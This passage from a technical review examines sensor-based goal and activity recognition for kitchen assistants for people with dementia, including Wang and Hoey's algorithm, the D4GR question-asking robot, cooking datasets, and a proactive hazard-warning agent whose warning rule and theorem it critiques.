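| Washing hands | 35.7% | Use soap |
| Making tea | 32.1% | Fill kettle |
| Making coffee | 32.1% | Fill kettle |

Wang and Hoey add up the probability of each next step across all the explanations. Filling the kettle is the most likely next step, at 64%, because tea and coffee both require it, even though washing hands is the most likely task. An assistant that looked up the next step of the most likely task would tell Helen to use soap, which by the algorithm's estimate is wrong nearly two times in three.

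### From a sensor reading to a new set of explanations

When a reading changes, the algorithm first estimates which step caused the change. Let $x$ be a possible step, $s$ the state of the kitchen before it, $s'$ the state after it and $o$ the new readings. Then

$$P(x \mid o) \propto P(x) \sum_{s}\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, x)\, P(o \mid s')\, P(s)$$

The transition probability $P(s' \mid s, x)$ is 0.999 if the step's preconditions held before and its effects hold afterwards, and 0.001 otherwise. The term $P(o \mid s')$ depends on how reliable the sensors are.

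Suppose Helen has either turned on the tap (prior probability 2/3) or switched on the kettle (1/3). The tap was almost certainly off before, and its sensor now reads "on". If the sensor is 95% reliable, this reading is 19 times as likely if she turned on the tap as if she switched on the kettle, so the probability that she turned on the tap rises to 97%. With an 80% reliable sensor, it rises to only 89%.

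The algorithm then updates its belief about the kitchen in a similar way and replaces each explanation with new ones. A new explanation's weight is the old explanation's probability multiplied by the probability of the step and by the probability that the person would carry out the task in this way. To limit calculation, it drops explanations with a probability below 0.001.

The algorithm allows a step to continue a task in progress or start another one. In one of Wang and Hoey's test cases, a person making coffee fills the kettle, switches it on, and washes their hands while the water heats. Turning on the tap a second time isn't the next step in making coffee, but it fits the start of hand washing. The resulting explanation contains two unfinished tasks, so the assistant can still remind the person about the kettle afterwards. However, Wang and Hoey leave steps shared between tasks to future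 work, so the algorithm could make mistakes when someone fills the kettle and then washes their hands under the same running tap.

To detect mistakes, the algorithm adds up the probabilities of all the expected steps and subtracts the total from 1. The result is the probability that something else happened. If it exceeds 0.75, a threshold Wang and Hoey chose by experiment, the algorithm treats the step as wrong. For example, if Helen turns off the tap before using soap, she has undone an earlier step. The algorithm then moves her progress back to the point before that step and prompts her to turn on the tap again.

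This test treats departures from the task network as wrong steps, even harmless ones such as rinsing twice. It does not flag a dangerous action that is part of the network.

### Accuracy as the sensors get worse

Wang and Hoey tested the algorithm in a simulator with 18 virtual sensors and no real people. They wrote 11 sequences of steps, some with mistakes, and ran each one 20 times at each level of sensor reliability. After every step, the algorithm scored half a point for ranking the true task first and half a point for predicting the correct next step. The table shows the average results for each kind of sequence.

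| Sequences | 99% reliable | 95% | 90% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One task, no mistakes | 100% | 99% | 97% | 96% |
| Two or more tasks, no mistakes | 99.5% | 99% | 92% | 83% |
| One task, with mistakes | 100% | 96% | 92% | 65% |
| Two or more tasks, with mistakes | 100% | 92% | 75% | 68% |

With many sensors, errors are common even when each sensor is fairly reliable. If 18 sensors are each 95% reliable, about one reading is wrong at any moment. At 80% reliability, three or four are wrong. The algorithm handles these errors well as long as the person makes no mistakes, because the task network allows few possible next steps.

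Mistakes remove much of that help, since a person's mistake and a sensor's error can produce the same reading. Suppose that Helen turns off the tap too early 5% of the time, and the sensor now reads "off". If the sensor is 99% reliable, there is an 84% chance that she really did turn off the tap. With a 95% reliable sensor the chance is 50%, and with an 80% reliable one it is 17%. Only the 99% reliable sensor would pass a threshold of 0.75 with one reading. With the others, the assistant would risk either ignoring a real mistake or correcting a person who had done nothing wrong.

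Results at 80% reliability also varied widely between sequences, from 44% to 96% for single tasks with mistakes. In some runs the algorithm stopped updating its explanations, so the probabilities stayed the same while the simulated person carried on. Wang and Hoey found that this usually happened when false readings, poor priors and wrong steps coincided. It would be a serious fault in a home, because the assistant's last estimate might still show a high probability long after the assistant had stopped following the person.

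A missing sensor is easier to deal with if the algorithm knows about it. Wang and Hoey treat it as a sensor with a reliability of 0.5. Such a sensor would be equally likely to report either state whatever the truth, so its readings would leave every probability unchanged. They summarise their tests with missing sensors as advice on where to install them:

- Keep the sensors that detect the first step of a task.
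- Keep any sensor that provides evidence about many different steps.
- Keep the sensors for steps that the person often gets wrong.
- If several sensors detect the same step, the algorithm can manage without one of them.

By these rules, the tap sensor is one of the most important in Helen's kitchen, because turning on the tap can begin all three tasks and she is known to leave it running. The advice does not cover a sensor that has failed without anyone noticing. An algorithm still set to treat a failed tap sensor as 95% reliable would take each "off" reading as strong evidence that nobody had touched the tap.

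### A robot that asks what the person just did

Wang and Hoey wanted help to be as unobtrusive as possible so that people keep a sense of independence, and their algorithm asks no questions. But asking the person a question can resolve uncertainty left by the sensor data. Idrees and colleagues built D4GR (Dialogue for Goal Recognition), which combines Wang and Hoey's algorithm with a POMDP that decides when to ask a question.

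In one example, a person making coffee decides to wash their hands, turns on the tap, forgets the soap and turns the tap off. The sensor readings fit neither making coffee nor a normal hand wash, so the robot names the action it considers most likely and asks whether that is correct. If the person says no, the robot tells them what it thinks they should do next.

The POMDP's state has four parts: the person's current task $G$, their latest action $\alpha$, the state of the kitchen $W$, and $q$, the action in the robot's latest question. The robot knows $q$ and has to infer the rest. At each step it can wait or ask about the most likely action, and it gives an instruction only after a negative answer. With sensor readings $o_w$ and a spoken answer $o_l$, the belief update is, in simplified form,

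$$P(G,\alpha,W \mid o_w,o_l) \propto P(G \mid W)\,P(W \mid o_w)\,P(\alpha \mid o_w)\,P(o_l \mid \alpha,q)$$

The first three terms come from Wang and Hoey's algorithm. The last describes how people answer. D4GR sorts answers into "yes" and "no" by looking for words such as "yeah" or "nope", and it assumes that these answers are almost always true:

| Situation | Probability of "yes" | Probability of "no" |
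|---|---|---|
| The robot asked about the right action | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| The robot asked about the wrong action | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| The robot did not ask | 0.50 | 0.50 |

D4GR assumes that people answer its questions correctly 99% of the time. Suppose the robot estimates a 60% chance that the person used soap and a 40% chance that they turned off the tap. If it asks about the soap and the person says no, the probability that they turned off the tap rises to 98.5%. If the person's answers were right only 80% of the time, it should rise to just 73%. The 99% assumption is a weak point because Idrees and colleagues designed D4GR for people with cognitive impairments, who may not remember what they did a moment ago.

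The robot earns 5 points for asking a question when the person is making a mistake, but loses 5 points if the person is acting correctly or the question names the wrong action. If it looks only one step ahead, it should ask when it is more than 50% sure both that the person has made a mistake and that it can name the action correctly. It earns nothing directly for becoming less uncertain.

### How much the questions helped

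Idrees and colleagues ran 880 simulated trials, using Wang and Hoey's kitchen tasks and a second set in which a person stacks lettered blocks to spell words. The simulation had 44 sensors, with reliabilities from 80% to 99%. They compared D4GR with Wang and Hoey's algorithm, which asks no questions, and with a version that asked the right question after every step.

With the least reliable sensors, D4GR identified the person's task 1% more often than the silent algorithm in both settings. Its accuracy in predicting the next action, which Idrees and colleagues call plan accuracy, was 4% higher in the kitchen and 2% higher with the blocks. The version that always asked was more accurate than D4GR, by 3% for tasks and 7% for next actions, but D4GR asked 68% fewer questions, with one after just under a third of the person's steps.

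D4GR asks far fewer questions than a robot that always asks, but it is less clear that it chose good moments to ask. Over 100 steps in the kitchen, D4GR would ask about 31 questions and make about 4 more correct predictions than it would by never asking, or one for every 8 questions. Always asking would produce about 11 more, or one for every 9. These figures are rough because Idrees and colleagues averaged some of their results over different conditions, but they suggest that D4GR gained about as much per question as a robot that always asked.

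Sensor quality also hardly changed how often D4GR asked questions. In the kitchen, it asked after 31% of steps when the sensors were 80% reliable and after 30% when they were 99% reliable. Idrees and colleagues explain that people's mistakes cause ambiguity even with good sensors. The reward probably contributes too, because it gives the robot no direct incentive to ask more when it can see less.

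D4GR's total reward in the kitchen averaged between −21 and −27 points per trial, better than the −42 to −73 of the version that always asked. But waiting has no penalty in the reward function, so a robot that never spoke would have scored zero. The same passage of the paper also mentions a penalty for not asking, which would change this comparison. Either way, a negative total means that many of D4GR's questions interrupted someone who was doing the right thing or named the wrong action.

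When the simulated person switched between tasks and the sensors were poor, D4GR was slightly less accurate than the silent algorithm. Idrees and colleagues attribute this to questions about irrelevant actions, whose answers distorted the set of explanations. D4GR also needed 11 to 14 seconds per step in the kitchen, compared with about 0.4 seconds for the silent algorithm. Idrees and colleagues consider the delay acceptable for tasks that are not urgent, but someone washing their hands may well have started the next step before D4GR asks its question.

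### What a small gain in simulation is worth

If Idrees and colleagues split the 880 trials evenly across the two settings and four levels of reliability, each combination had 110 trials. With so few trials, a difference of one percentage point could easily arise by chance. The four-point gain in the kitchen is more convincing, and it makes sense that truthful answers would improve a robot's predictions.

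The conditions also favoured both programs, because the simulated people performed tasks from the same hand-written network that the programs used to recognise them. Even their mistakes consisted of steps from that network, whereas a real person might do something outside it, such as putting the coffee in the kettle or leaving to answer the phone. Krüger, Nyolt and colleagues (2014) warn in *Computational State Space Models for Activity and Intention Recognition* that simulated data exaggerates accuracy when the same model generates and recognises the actions.

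Asking could help more or less outside the simulator than in it. Real mistakes are more varied, which gives the robot more to ask about, but real answers are less dependable. Idrees and colleagues showed that D4GR could run on Kuri, a small social robot, while one person made coffee and washed their hands. However, they still simulated the sensors' reliability, and they left a study with the intended users to future work.

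### Body-worn sensors and the order of readings

Krüger and colleagues used recordings of real people to test what they call a computational state space model, which combines a planning model with probabilities. The program generates possible sequences of actions from rules (for example, a person must take a carrot before cutting it) and uses sensor readings to estimate which state the person has reached. Without the rules, a program would have to learn this knowledge from many recordings.

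Seven volunteers prepared a meal, set the table, ate and cleaned up while wearing motion sensors on their lower arms, lower legs and upper back. The kitchen was staged, with props in place of some equipment such as the stove, but the volunteers could act in any order that was physically possible. They took 92 actions on average, and the model had hundreds of millions of states.

A model of that size needs an efficient way to track possibilities. Someone can put a plate, a glass and a spoon on the table in six orders, all of which lead to the same state. A common method, the particle filter, follows many simulated cases and can waste a lot of them on duplicates of one state. Krüger and colleagues instead used a marginal filter, which stores each state once and adds up the probabilities of all the routes to it. It was about 10 percentage points more accurate than the particle filter on average,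 and 20 points more with the best sensor data.

The program had to assign each moment to one of 16 kinds of action, such as taking, washing or turning something on. Krüger and colleagues compared it with a classifier that handles each moment separately and with a hidden Markov model, which learns from labelled recordings how often one kind of action follows another.

| Method | Using readings up to that moment | Using the whole recording |
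|---|---|---|
| Each moment separately | 65% | – |
| Hidden Markov model | 73% | 78% |
| Computational state space model | 77% | 84% |

Only the first column is relevant to an assistant that has to help during the meal, and even those figures are optimistic. Krüger and colleagues built and tested all the models on the same seven recordings. They also rearranged the sensor readings so that neighbouring ones were statistically independent. The hidden Markov model beat separate classification of each moment by 11.7 points with the rearranged readings but by only 1.7 points with the original ones.

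The reason is the same as for the tap sensor with the stuck contact. A wrist sensor that confuses stirring with washing will probably repeat the mistake a quarter of a second later, when the hand is still moving in the same way. A live assistant receives its readings in their original order, so it cannot use the method that Krüger and colleagues used to avoid the problem.

### People cooking what they liked

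Everyone in that experiment prepared the same meal, so there was no goal to recognise. *What's cooking and why* (Yordanova, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2017) applies the same approach to unscripted cooking. The recordings come from a terraced house in Bristol that a research project had fitted with sensors. Participants asked for ingredients and cooked whatever they wanted. Some left the room or used their own electrical devices between steps. The 15 recordings range from 8 actions for a glass of juice to 199 for a ready meal and pasta.

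The sensors measured room temperature, humidity and movement, the use of water and electricity, and whether certain cupboards and drawers were open. Participants wore a head-mounted camera only so that the researchers could label the actions afterwards. The model had rules for eight kinds of action: moving, getting something, putting something down, preparing food, eating, drinking, cleaning and "unknown". It generated 450,144 states and about 21.9 million valid plans from these rules.

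Yordanova and colleagues' system recognised actions poorly. Its decision tree, which converts the sensor readings at each moment into probabilities for eight kinds of action, was right 52% of the time on the recordings used to train it. When it was trained on one recording and tested on the others, a more realistic test, its accuracy dropped to 39%. Adding rules about which action sequences are possible improved accuracy on the training recordings but made no significant difference in the more realistic test.

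Yordanova, Lüdtke and colleagues (2019), in *Analysing Cooking Behaviour in Home Settings*, tried 4,096 combinations of sensors with a hidden Markov model. Accuracy ranged from 27% to 43%. The best combination consisted of the sensors for the fridge's electricity use and one cupboard door, the movement sensor, and the hot and cold water meters. Adding the humidity sensor made the results worse on average. Depth cameras that tracked the person's position did not help either, perhaps because people prepare food all over the kitchen. The main difficulty was that different actions produced identical readings. A cupboard door sensor, for instance, gives the same reading whether the person is taking out a pan or putting one away.

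The 2019 paper nevertheless reports a median accuracy of 100% for recognising which meals and drinks people were making, compared with 12% for a hidden Markov model. To obtain that result, Yordanova and colleagues gave the correct goal twice the prior probability of any other goal. A program that ignored the sensors and always chose the goal with the highest prior would also have scored 100%. An assistant in a real kitchen could set its priors to favour what the person usually cooks, but it would not know in advance what they are cooking today.

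The way of scoring was also lenient. It measured the share of the returned goals that were correct:

$$\text{score} = \frac{|\text{returned goals} \cap \text{true goals}|}{|\text{returned goals}|}$$

One participant made pasta, coffee and tea. A program that returned only pasta would have received full marks.

Yordanova and colleagues also used the program to infer whether each meal or drink was healthy. With the helpful priors, it surprisingly did better when it used the less accurate decision tree. That fits this interpretation of the result, because vague sensor readings won't overturn an answer the priors already get right, as more definite but faulty ones can. Yordanova and colleagues suggest that the ambiguous readings let the program rely on its priors and rules.

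The results with equal priors are better evidence for the method. It still told healthy meals from unhealthy ones significantly better than the hidden Markov model when both used the less accurate tree. But when they had to identify everything a participant made as a single combined goal, the hidden Markov model did better with the more accurate tree. So the rules can help in some conditions, but the 100% figure is weak evidence of how well an assistant would recognise an unfamiliar person's dinner.

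### Motion sensors on the pan and the spoon

None of these cooking experiments recorded people with dementia, and the sensor data researchers do have from such people's homes is much less detailed. *A Markov Chain Model for Identifying Changes in Daily Activity Patterns* (2023) uses data from 73 households of people with dementia or mild cognitive impairment, averaging 427 days each. It uses kitchen activity as a stand-in for eating and drinking. Such data may show that someone's routine has changed over several weeks, but it could not show that they forgot to turn off the stove.

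To record individual mistakes, Yordanova, Hein and Kirste, in *Kitchen Task Assessment Dataset for Measuring Errors due to Cognitive Impairments*, asked 12 people to act them out. The task was to cook pudding from milk and a packet mix, as in a clinical test of how much help a person needs in the kitchen. Each participant made the pudding once normally and once with an error typical of dementia. The recordings, made in Rostock and published in 2020, cover six types of error, with two examples of each:

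- failing to begin the task
- failing to gather the necessary items
- leaving out steps
- doing steps in the wrong order
- acting unsafely
- not recognising when the task is finished

Many earlier systems identified objects with RFID tags, small radio labels that occasionally signal that an object is close to a reader. The Rostock team instead taped small motion sensors to 37 objects and compared the objects' movements with those of the participants' wrists, a method that needs no training data. If a spoon and a wrist move the same way at the same time, the person is probably holding the spoon.

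The comparison was correct 96.6% of the time when it used both hands and two types of motion measurement. This figure makes the method look better than it is, because objects lie unused most of the time, and a program that always answered "not in use" would have been right 86% of the time. It is more useful to know that about one in seven reports of an object in use was false, and that the method missed about one in nine real uses. Those are still good results compared with the Bristol kitchen, where a sensor on a cupboard door could not show what the person had taken out. However, someone has to fit and maintain a battery-powered sensor on every relevant object.

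Labelling such recordings also takes a long time. According to *Creating and Exploring Semantic Annotation for Behaviour Analysis*, a trained annotator needed about three months to label one set of recordings from a real kitchen in detail, whereas coarse labels took a week. In *Enhancing Kitchen Activity Recognition*, Zolfaghari, Stoev and Yordanova (2024) revised the labels of the Rostock recordings and compared several recognition methods on the relabelled data. The University of Greifswald (2025) later posted this new version. *HelpMeOut* (2026), a benchmark for noticing errors in household tasks, cites the original recordings.

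The best method in Zolfaghari and colleagues' comparison combined a hidden Markov model with a random forest, a classifier that combines the predictions of many decision trees. It reached an F1 score of 74.1% for all actions and 81.4% for the most common ones. These averages give more weight to frequent actions. A cook stirs for minutes but turns off the stove in a second, so a method can fail to detect the stove being turned off and still score well. The F1 scores measure how well the methods name actions, which is a step towards the purpose Mälardalen University's *Smart Kitchens* (2025) gives for the work, alerting people in time to prevent accidents.

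In one of the Rostock recordings, the participant puts down the instructions, walks to the fridge, opens it, waits, closes it and walks back to the table. They wait there again until the recording ends, after less than a minute. A program could name every action correctly without detecting that the person had failed to begin cooking. Wang and Hoey's algorithm could compare the actions with a task, but it runs only when a sensor reading changes, and it has no model of how long steps take. Nothing would trigger a prompt while the person stood at the table.

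## Predicting that a person is heading for a hazard they do not know about

Wang and Hoey's algorithm flags a possible mistake when a person's action does not fit any of its known tasks. This would not help someone who walks across the kitchen to switch on an oven, unaware of oil on the floor. Each step is a sensible way to reach the oven, and the person would take the same steps if the floor were clean. To predict the accident, an observer has to compare what the person believes about the kitchen with what is true.

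Caglar and Sreedharan (2024), in *HELP! Providing Proactive Support in the Presence of Knowledge Asymmetry*, describe an agent that estimates the probability that a person is following a plan that would work if the kitchen were as they believe, but fails in the real one. The agent then finds the smallest set of facts it could tell the person to prevent the failure, and decides when to speak. It has no body, so it can only give information.

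### A kitchen with a one-way door

Caglar and Sreedharan's kitchen is a grid of 9 by 7 squares. A person starts at (4,7) and wants to switch on either of two ovens, at (2,1) and (8,1). They can move one square at a time in any direction, including diagonally, and each move counts as one step. A wall divides the room, and people can go through its door at (5,4) only from left to right. Oil spills block the way to the right-hand oven. The agent knows about the oil but the person does not, perhaps because it was not there on their last visit. The exact squares of the oil in the map below are invented.

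```
       1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8  9
  1    .  L  .  .  #  .  o  R  .      L, R  ovens
  2    .  .  .  .  #  .  o  o  o      o     oil
  3    .  .  .  .  #  .  .  .  .      #     wall
  4    .  .  .  .  D  .  .  .  .      D     one-way door
  5    .  .  .  .  #  .  .  .  .      S     start
  6    .  .  .  .  #  .  .  .  .
  7    .  .  .  S  #  .  .  .  .
```

Both ovens are six moves from the start. If the person walks to (4,6) and then (4,5), they could still be heading for either one. The agent can't be sure they want the right-hand oven until they go through the door, which may be their next step.

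By then, a warning can still keep the person from slipping, but it comes too late for them to complete the task, because they cannot go back through the door and the only way to the right-hand oven crosses the oil. Caglar and Sreedharan therefore count any state from which the person can no longer reach the goal as a failure, so in this kitchen the person fails on going through the door, before reaching the oil.

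The robot in *MindHelper* waits until a false belief delays the person before it steps in. That works for a misplaced apple, but it would be too late when the person is heading for a hazard they do not know about.

### Two kitchens in one planning model

The agent needs $P_F$, the total probability of all the plans that seem to work but fail. Listing them is impractical because the number of possible plans grows exponentially. Caglar and Sreedharan avoid this by building a single planning model that tracks two versions of the kitchen, the person's and the real one. The model has two copies of every fact and one additional fact, `plan_fail`, which serves as a flag. A move from square A to square B looks roughly like this:

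```
move(A, B)
  preconditions:  at(A), no_oil(B)
  effects:        at(B), not at(A)

  if real_at(A) and real_no_oil(B) hold, and plan_fail does not:
                  real_at(B), not real_at(A)
  if real_at(A) or real_no_oil(B) does not hold:
                  plan_fail
```

The preconditions come from the person's version, so a planner can use any action the person thinks is possible. If the action is also possible in the real kitchen, both versions change together. If it is not, the flag goes up and stays up, and the real version stops changing. Here is what happens when someone comes through the door and walks diagonally to the right-hand oven:

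| Action | Person's version | Real version | `plan_fail` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go through the door | At (5,4) | At (5,4) | No |
| Move to (6,3) | At (6,3) | At (6,3) | No |
| Move to (7,2) | At (7,2) | At (6,3) | Yes |
| Move to (8,1) | At (8,1) | At (6,3) | Yes |
| Switch on the oven | Oven on | Oven off | Yes |

The real version records only that the plan stopped working at (6,3), and does not describe a fall, because the designer modelled oil as making a move impossible. The agent can only recognise hazards that someone has written into the model this way.

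Predicting failure is now a goal recognition problem with two candidate goals:

- `oven_on` and `plan_fail`
- `oven_on` and not `plan_fail`

A person following a plan for the top goal wrongly believes that they will succeed. $P_F$ is the probability of this goal given the actions seen so far.

Caglar and Sreedharan assume the person follows the noisy-rational model with $\beta = 1$ and estimate $P_F$ with Ramírez and Geffner's cost-difference method. At (4,5), the lowest-cost failing and successful plans have the same cost, and the person's steps so far fit both equally well. With equal priors, the method therefore gives a failure probability of 50%. Once the person has gone through the door, no successful plan remains and the probability is 100%.

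### How far to trust the 50%

The 50% depends on the priors for the two goals, which Caglar and Sreedharan do not give. Before the person acts, the cost-difference method returns the prior. With equal priors, it would put the chance of failure at 50% even if the only failing route were a long detour that hardly anyone would take.

The definition of $P_F$ gives a different number because it sums over plans, whereas the cost-difference method compares only the lowest-cost plan of each kind. The map above has 68 shortest routes to the left-hand oven and 2 to the right-hand one. If the person chose at random among these 70 routes, the probability of failure would be 3% at the start. Once the person reaches (4,5), nine shortest routes lead to the left-hand oven and one to the right-hand one, so the probability would be 10%.

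Neither number is clearly right. People probably choose an oven and then a way to reach it, so counting routes repeats the mistake described in *LESS is More*, where listing more routes on one side made that side look more popular. A record of which oven the person normally uses would give a better prior than either calculation.

The flag misses plans in which every action is possible but the goal is not reached. Suppose the right-hand oven is unplugged and the person does not know it. They can still walk to it and press the switch, so `plan_fail` never becomes true, but the oven stays cold. Caglar and Sreedharan's proof that the flag detects every failing plan assumes that such a plan must contain an impossible action. The designer could detect this failure by also checking whether the real oven is on at the end of the plan.

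### The smallest set of facts to tell the person

The agent could correct all of the person's false beliefs, but a long list of corrections may overwhelm them and hide the important ones. Caglar and Sreedharan's example of an irrelevant correction is a change in the weather, which doesn't affect which oven to use. They look for the smallest set of true facts that would rule out every failing plan the person might choose.

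They adapt a search method for robots that explain their own behaviour, from *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017). One of that paper's examples is Fetch, a robot that has to tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves. Someone who does not know this will wonder why Fetch tucks in its arm before carrying a block across the room. The robot could describe every difference between its model and the person's, but it only needs to explain that moving requires a tucked arm to make its plan look like the best one.

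To find that fact, the program starts with the person's model and corrects one item at a time, trying smaller sets of corrections before larger ones. It stops when the robot's plan is optimal in the corrected model. Caglar and Sreedharan's program uses the same search but stops when a planner can no longer find any plan that reaches the person's goal with `plan_fail` true.

On the map above, the person is wrong about four oily squares. Suppose they are also wrong about the weather. The agent could choose among 32 combinations of these five errors to mention. If it mentions only three of the oily squares, the person can still plan a route through the fourth, so the smallest sufficient message names all four and leaves out the weather.

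The number of combinations doubles with each additional difference between the two models, so the search can become very slow. In a block-stacking domain, Chakraborti and colleagues' search took 2 to 19 seconds when the models differed in 3 ways, and between 48 seconds and almost two hours when they differed in 10. The resulting explanations still included only two or three of the ten differing facts.

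An agent in a kitchen could do this search in advance. If a set of facts rules out every failing plan at the start, it will still do so later, because the person's remaining options are a subset of the original ones. But the message may be longer than necessary by the time the agent delivers it. For example, it might mention a wet patch by the sink that the person has already passed. Caglar and Sreedharan found that the smallest message shrank as the person progressed in two of the three domains where they measured it, and stayed the same size in the third. The search took 279 seconds on average, which is a strong reason to start early.

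A short message can also become insufficient when the person learns something new. Suppose there is another oil spill in the pantry, and the person wrongly believes that the pantry door is stuck. The agent has no reason to mention this spill, since none of the person's plans go through the pantry. If they later find that the door opens, they may walk into the oil. Chakraborti and colleagues describe the same weakness in their shortest explanations and offer a longer kind that remains valid whatever else the person learns. In a planetary rover domain, the longer explanations took 34 to 63 minutes to compute, while the shortest took less than two minutes.

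The test for a sufficient message is also limited because it does not require the person to have a working plan left. If the agent describes the oil after the person has gone through the door, the message passes the test because the person has no plans left that could fail, even though they are stuck. The agent therefore needs a separate rule for when to speak.

### Deriving the warning rule

Caglar and Sreedharan treat the decision to warn a person as a POMDP in which the agent either warns or waits at each step. The person's plan is the only thing the agent cannot observe. They reject warning everyone immediately, even though it would prevent the most failures, because unnecessary warnings demand attention and may teach people to ignore the agent. They assume that a warned person always succeeds, so the agent never has to warn twice.

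Solving the POMDP exactly would take too long, so they approximate the cost of waiting by looking one step ahead. Let a warning cost 1 and a failure cost $r$. Let $q$ be the probability that someone on a failing plan fails at the next step. If they fail, the cost is $r$. If they do not, the approximation assumes that the agent will warn them afterwards, at a cost of 1. People on safe plans cost nothing. The estimated cost of waiting is therefore

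$$\hat{C}_{\text{wait}} = P_F\,[\,q r + (1-q)\,] = P_F\,[\,1 + q(r-1)\,]$$

The agent warns when this is greater than 1, the cost of warning now, which means when

$$P_F > \frac{1}{1+q(r-1)}$$

The table shows how high the failure probability must be before the agent speaks.

| Chance that a failing plan fails at the next step ($q$) | Failure costs 2 warnings ($r = 2$) | Failure costs 10 warnings ($r = 10$) |
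|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never warns | Never warns |
| 0.2 | 83% | 36% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 18% |
| 1 | 50% | 10% |

In the kitchen, the agent stays silent at the start and at (4,6) because nobody can reach the door in one step from either position, so $q$ is 0. At (4,5), someone taking a shortest route to the right-hand oven must go through the door next, so $q$ is 1. With $r = 10$, the agent warns only if the probability of failure is above 10%. The cost-difference method gives 50%, so the agent warns the person just before the door, as Caglar and Sreedharan recommend.

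With $r = 2$, the agent would say nothing, because its 50% estimate is not above the 50% threshold. The estimate would reach 100% one step later, when the person was already trapped. With $r = 10$ and the estimate from counting routes, the agent would also say nothing, because both the estimate and the threshold are exactly 10%.

A value of 2 means that letting a person fail is only as bad as giving two warnings. That might be reasonable for a wasted trip to a cold oven, but hardly for a fall on an oily floor. If a fall is as bad as 100 warnings, then when the person's next step is the dangerous one, the agent should warn them if the probability of a fall is above 1%. Nearly all of its warnings could then go to people who were never in danger.

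### Can the agent warn too late?

Caglar and Sreedharan claim in a theorem that their formula never underestimates the cost of waiting, so an agent that uses it never warns later than the optimal policy. A small counterexample, not in their paper, shows that this is wrong.

In a hypothetical example, ten people are walking along a corridor that leads to a safe oven. The corridor has two one-way doors, each leading to a room with oil on the floor. One person will go through the nearest door at the next step, four will go through the other door one step later, and five will walk on to the oven. Until someone turns off, they all behave the same way, so the agent cannot tell who will go where. The penalty is 1 for a warning and 4 for a failure.

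For each person, the probability of failure is 0.5, and a fifth of the failing plans fail at the next step. The formula gives

$$\hat{C}_{\text{wait}} = 0.5 \times (0.2 \times 4 + 0.8 \times 1) = 0.8$$

This is less than 1, so the agent waits. One person then goes through the nearest door, which costs 4. Nine people remain, and the agent still does not know which four are about to fail. It warns all nine at a cost of 9, because letting the four fail would cost 16. The total is 13, or 1.3 per person, compared with 1 per person for warning all ten at the start. The optimal policy warns immediately, but the agent warns one step later, after one person has failed.

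| | Estimated by the formula | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| One person fails at the next step | 4 | 4 |
| Warnings to the four who would fail later | 4 | 4 |
| Warnings to the five who were safe | 0 | 5 |
| Cost per person | 0.8 | 1.3 |

The formula leaves out the five unnecessary warnings because it assumes that after one step the agent will know which people have a failing plan and warn only those people.

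The published proof relies on the same assumption. It compares the formula with QMDP, a standard approximation that treats all partial observability as disappearing after a single step (*Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs*, 2014). Caglar and Sreedharan state that QMDP overestimates the cost of waiting. However, *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) proves that QMDP never underestimates the reward an agent can achieve, and so never overestimates the cost, because an agent that will soon know everything can do at least as well as one that will not.

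If all warnings cost the same and later costs count as much as present ones, the formula never overestimates the cost of waiting. Each person on a failing plan eventually adds at least the cost of one warning, because the agent either warns them or lets them fail. The formula includes these costs but omits any warnings to people on safe plans. An agent that uses it may therefore warn later than the optimal policy, but never earlier. Caglar and Sreedharan's POMDP gives later costs somewhat less weight, so the formula could overestimate the cost of waiting in some cases. In the corridor, though, warning immediately is still better as long as a cost one step later counts for more than two thirds of a present one.

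The guarantee would hold if the agent instead warned whenever the failure probability is above $1/r$ and a failure is possible at the next step. Never warning has an expected cost of $rP_F$. Waiting one step and then warning everyone who has not failed has an expected cost of $1 + P_F\,q(r-1)$. The optimal policy is at least as good as either of these, so an immediate warning, which has a cost of 1, can be preferable only if both expected costs are above 1. These two requirements are equivalent to the two conditions in the rule.

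In the corridor, this agent would warn at the start, because 0.5 is above 0.25. But it would also give more unnecessary warnings. Suppose that $r = 10$ and only 1% of failing plans fail at the next step. Under the safer rule, the agent speaks when the failure probability is above 10%, rather than waiting until it is above 92% as under the original rule.

### Results in four planning domains

Caglar and Sreedharan tested their approach on simulated people in four standard planning domains: Elevator, Rovers, Gripper and Zenotravel. For each domain, they made five versions of the person's model by randomly removing five preconditions or delete effects (facts that an action makes false). Combining these with five problems gave 25 pairs of models per domain. The simulated person therefore did not know some of the rules of the task, whereas the person in the kitchen knows the rules but not where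 the oil is.

They compared the early-warning method with an agent that warns once failure is more likely than success. The table gives the results with an optimal planner.

| Domain | Average step of failure | Threshold method: average step of warning | Threshold method: failures not prevented | Early method: average step of warning | Run time, threshold method | Run time, early method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
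| Elevator | 4.0 | 3.2 | 3.6 of 5 | 0.95 | 3 s | 77 s |
| Rovers | 7.0 | 6.9 | 4.8 of 5 | 2.9 | 17 s | 1,801 s |
| Gripper | 3.4 | 3.2 | 4.8 of 5 | 1.2 | 6 s | 154 s |
| Zenotravel | 4.2 | 3.5 | 4.2 of 5 | 0.5 | 7 s | 1,553 s |

The early method prevented all 100 failures, while the threshold method failed to prevent 87. With a faster planner that does not guarantee an optimal plan, the early method again prevented all 100 and the threshold method missed 70. The faster planner cut the early method's run times to between 73 and 904 seconds.

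These results support the point about the one-way door, that an agent which waits until failure is likely will often warn too late. They are much weaker evidence for the warning rule, because the rule as published could not have produced them. Caglar and Sreedharan set the cost of a failure at twice that of a warning ($r = 2$), so the rule requires a failure probability above $1/(1+q)$, which is never less than 50%. The threshold method warns as soon as the probability passes 50%, so the early method should never warn before the threshold method does, but in the table it warns two to four steps earlier on average. The program may have used a different formula or different costs. Caglar (2025), in *Investigating the Applications of Model Reasoning for Human-Aware AI Systems*, repeats the theorem, the costs and the results without resolving the discrepancy.

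An agent that always warned people at the start would also prevent every failure, but Caglar and Sreedharan reject that policy because it gives unnecessary warnings. In Zenotravel, their own agent's average warning came after half a step, so it must often have warned people before they had done anything. They do not report how often those warnings were unnecessary. To measure this, they would need to run the agent on people with safe plans and count how often it interrupted them.

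The run times would rule out live use in a kitchen, which someone can cross in a few seconds. The early method took between one and thirty minutes for tasks of about five to nine actions, not counting the search for what to say. An agent could calculate the failure probabilities for every square in advance, which is feasible for a small grid and a fixed set of hazards, but it would have to recalculate them after each new spill.

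### What the agent must know about the person

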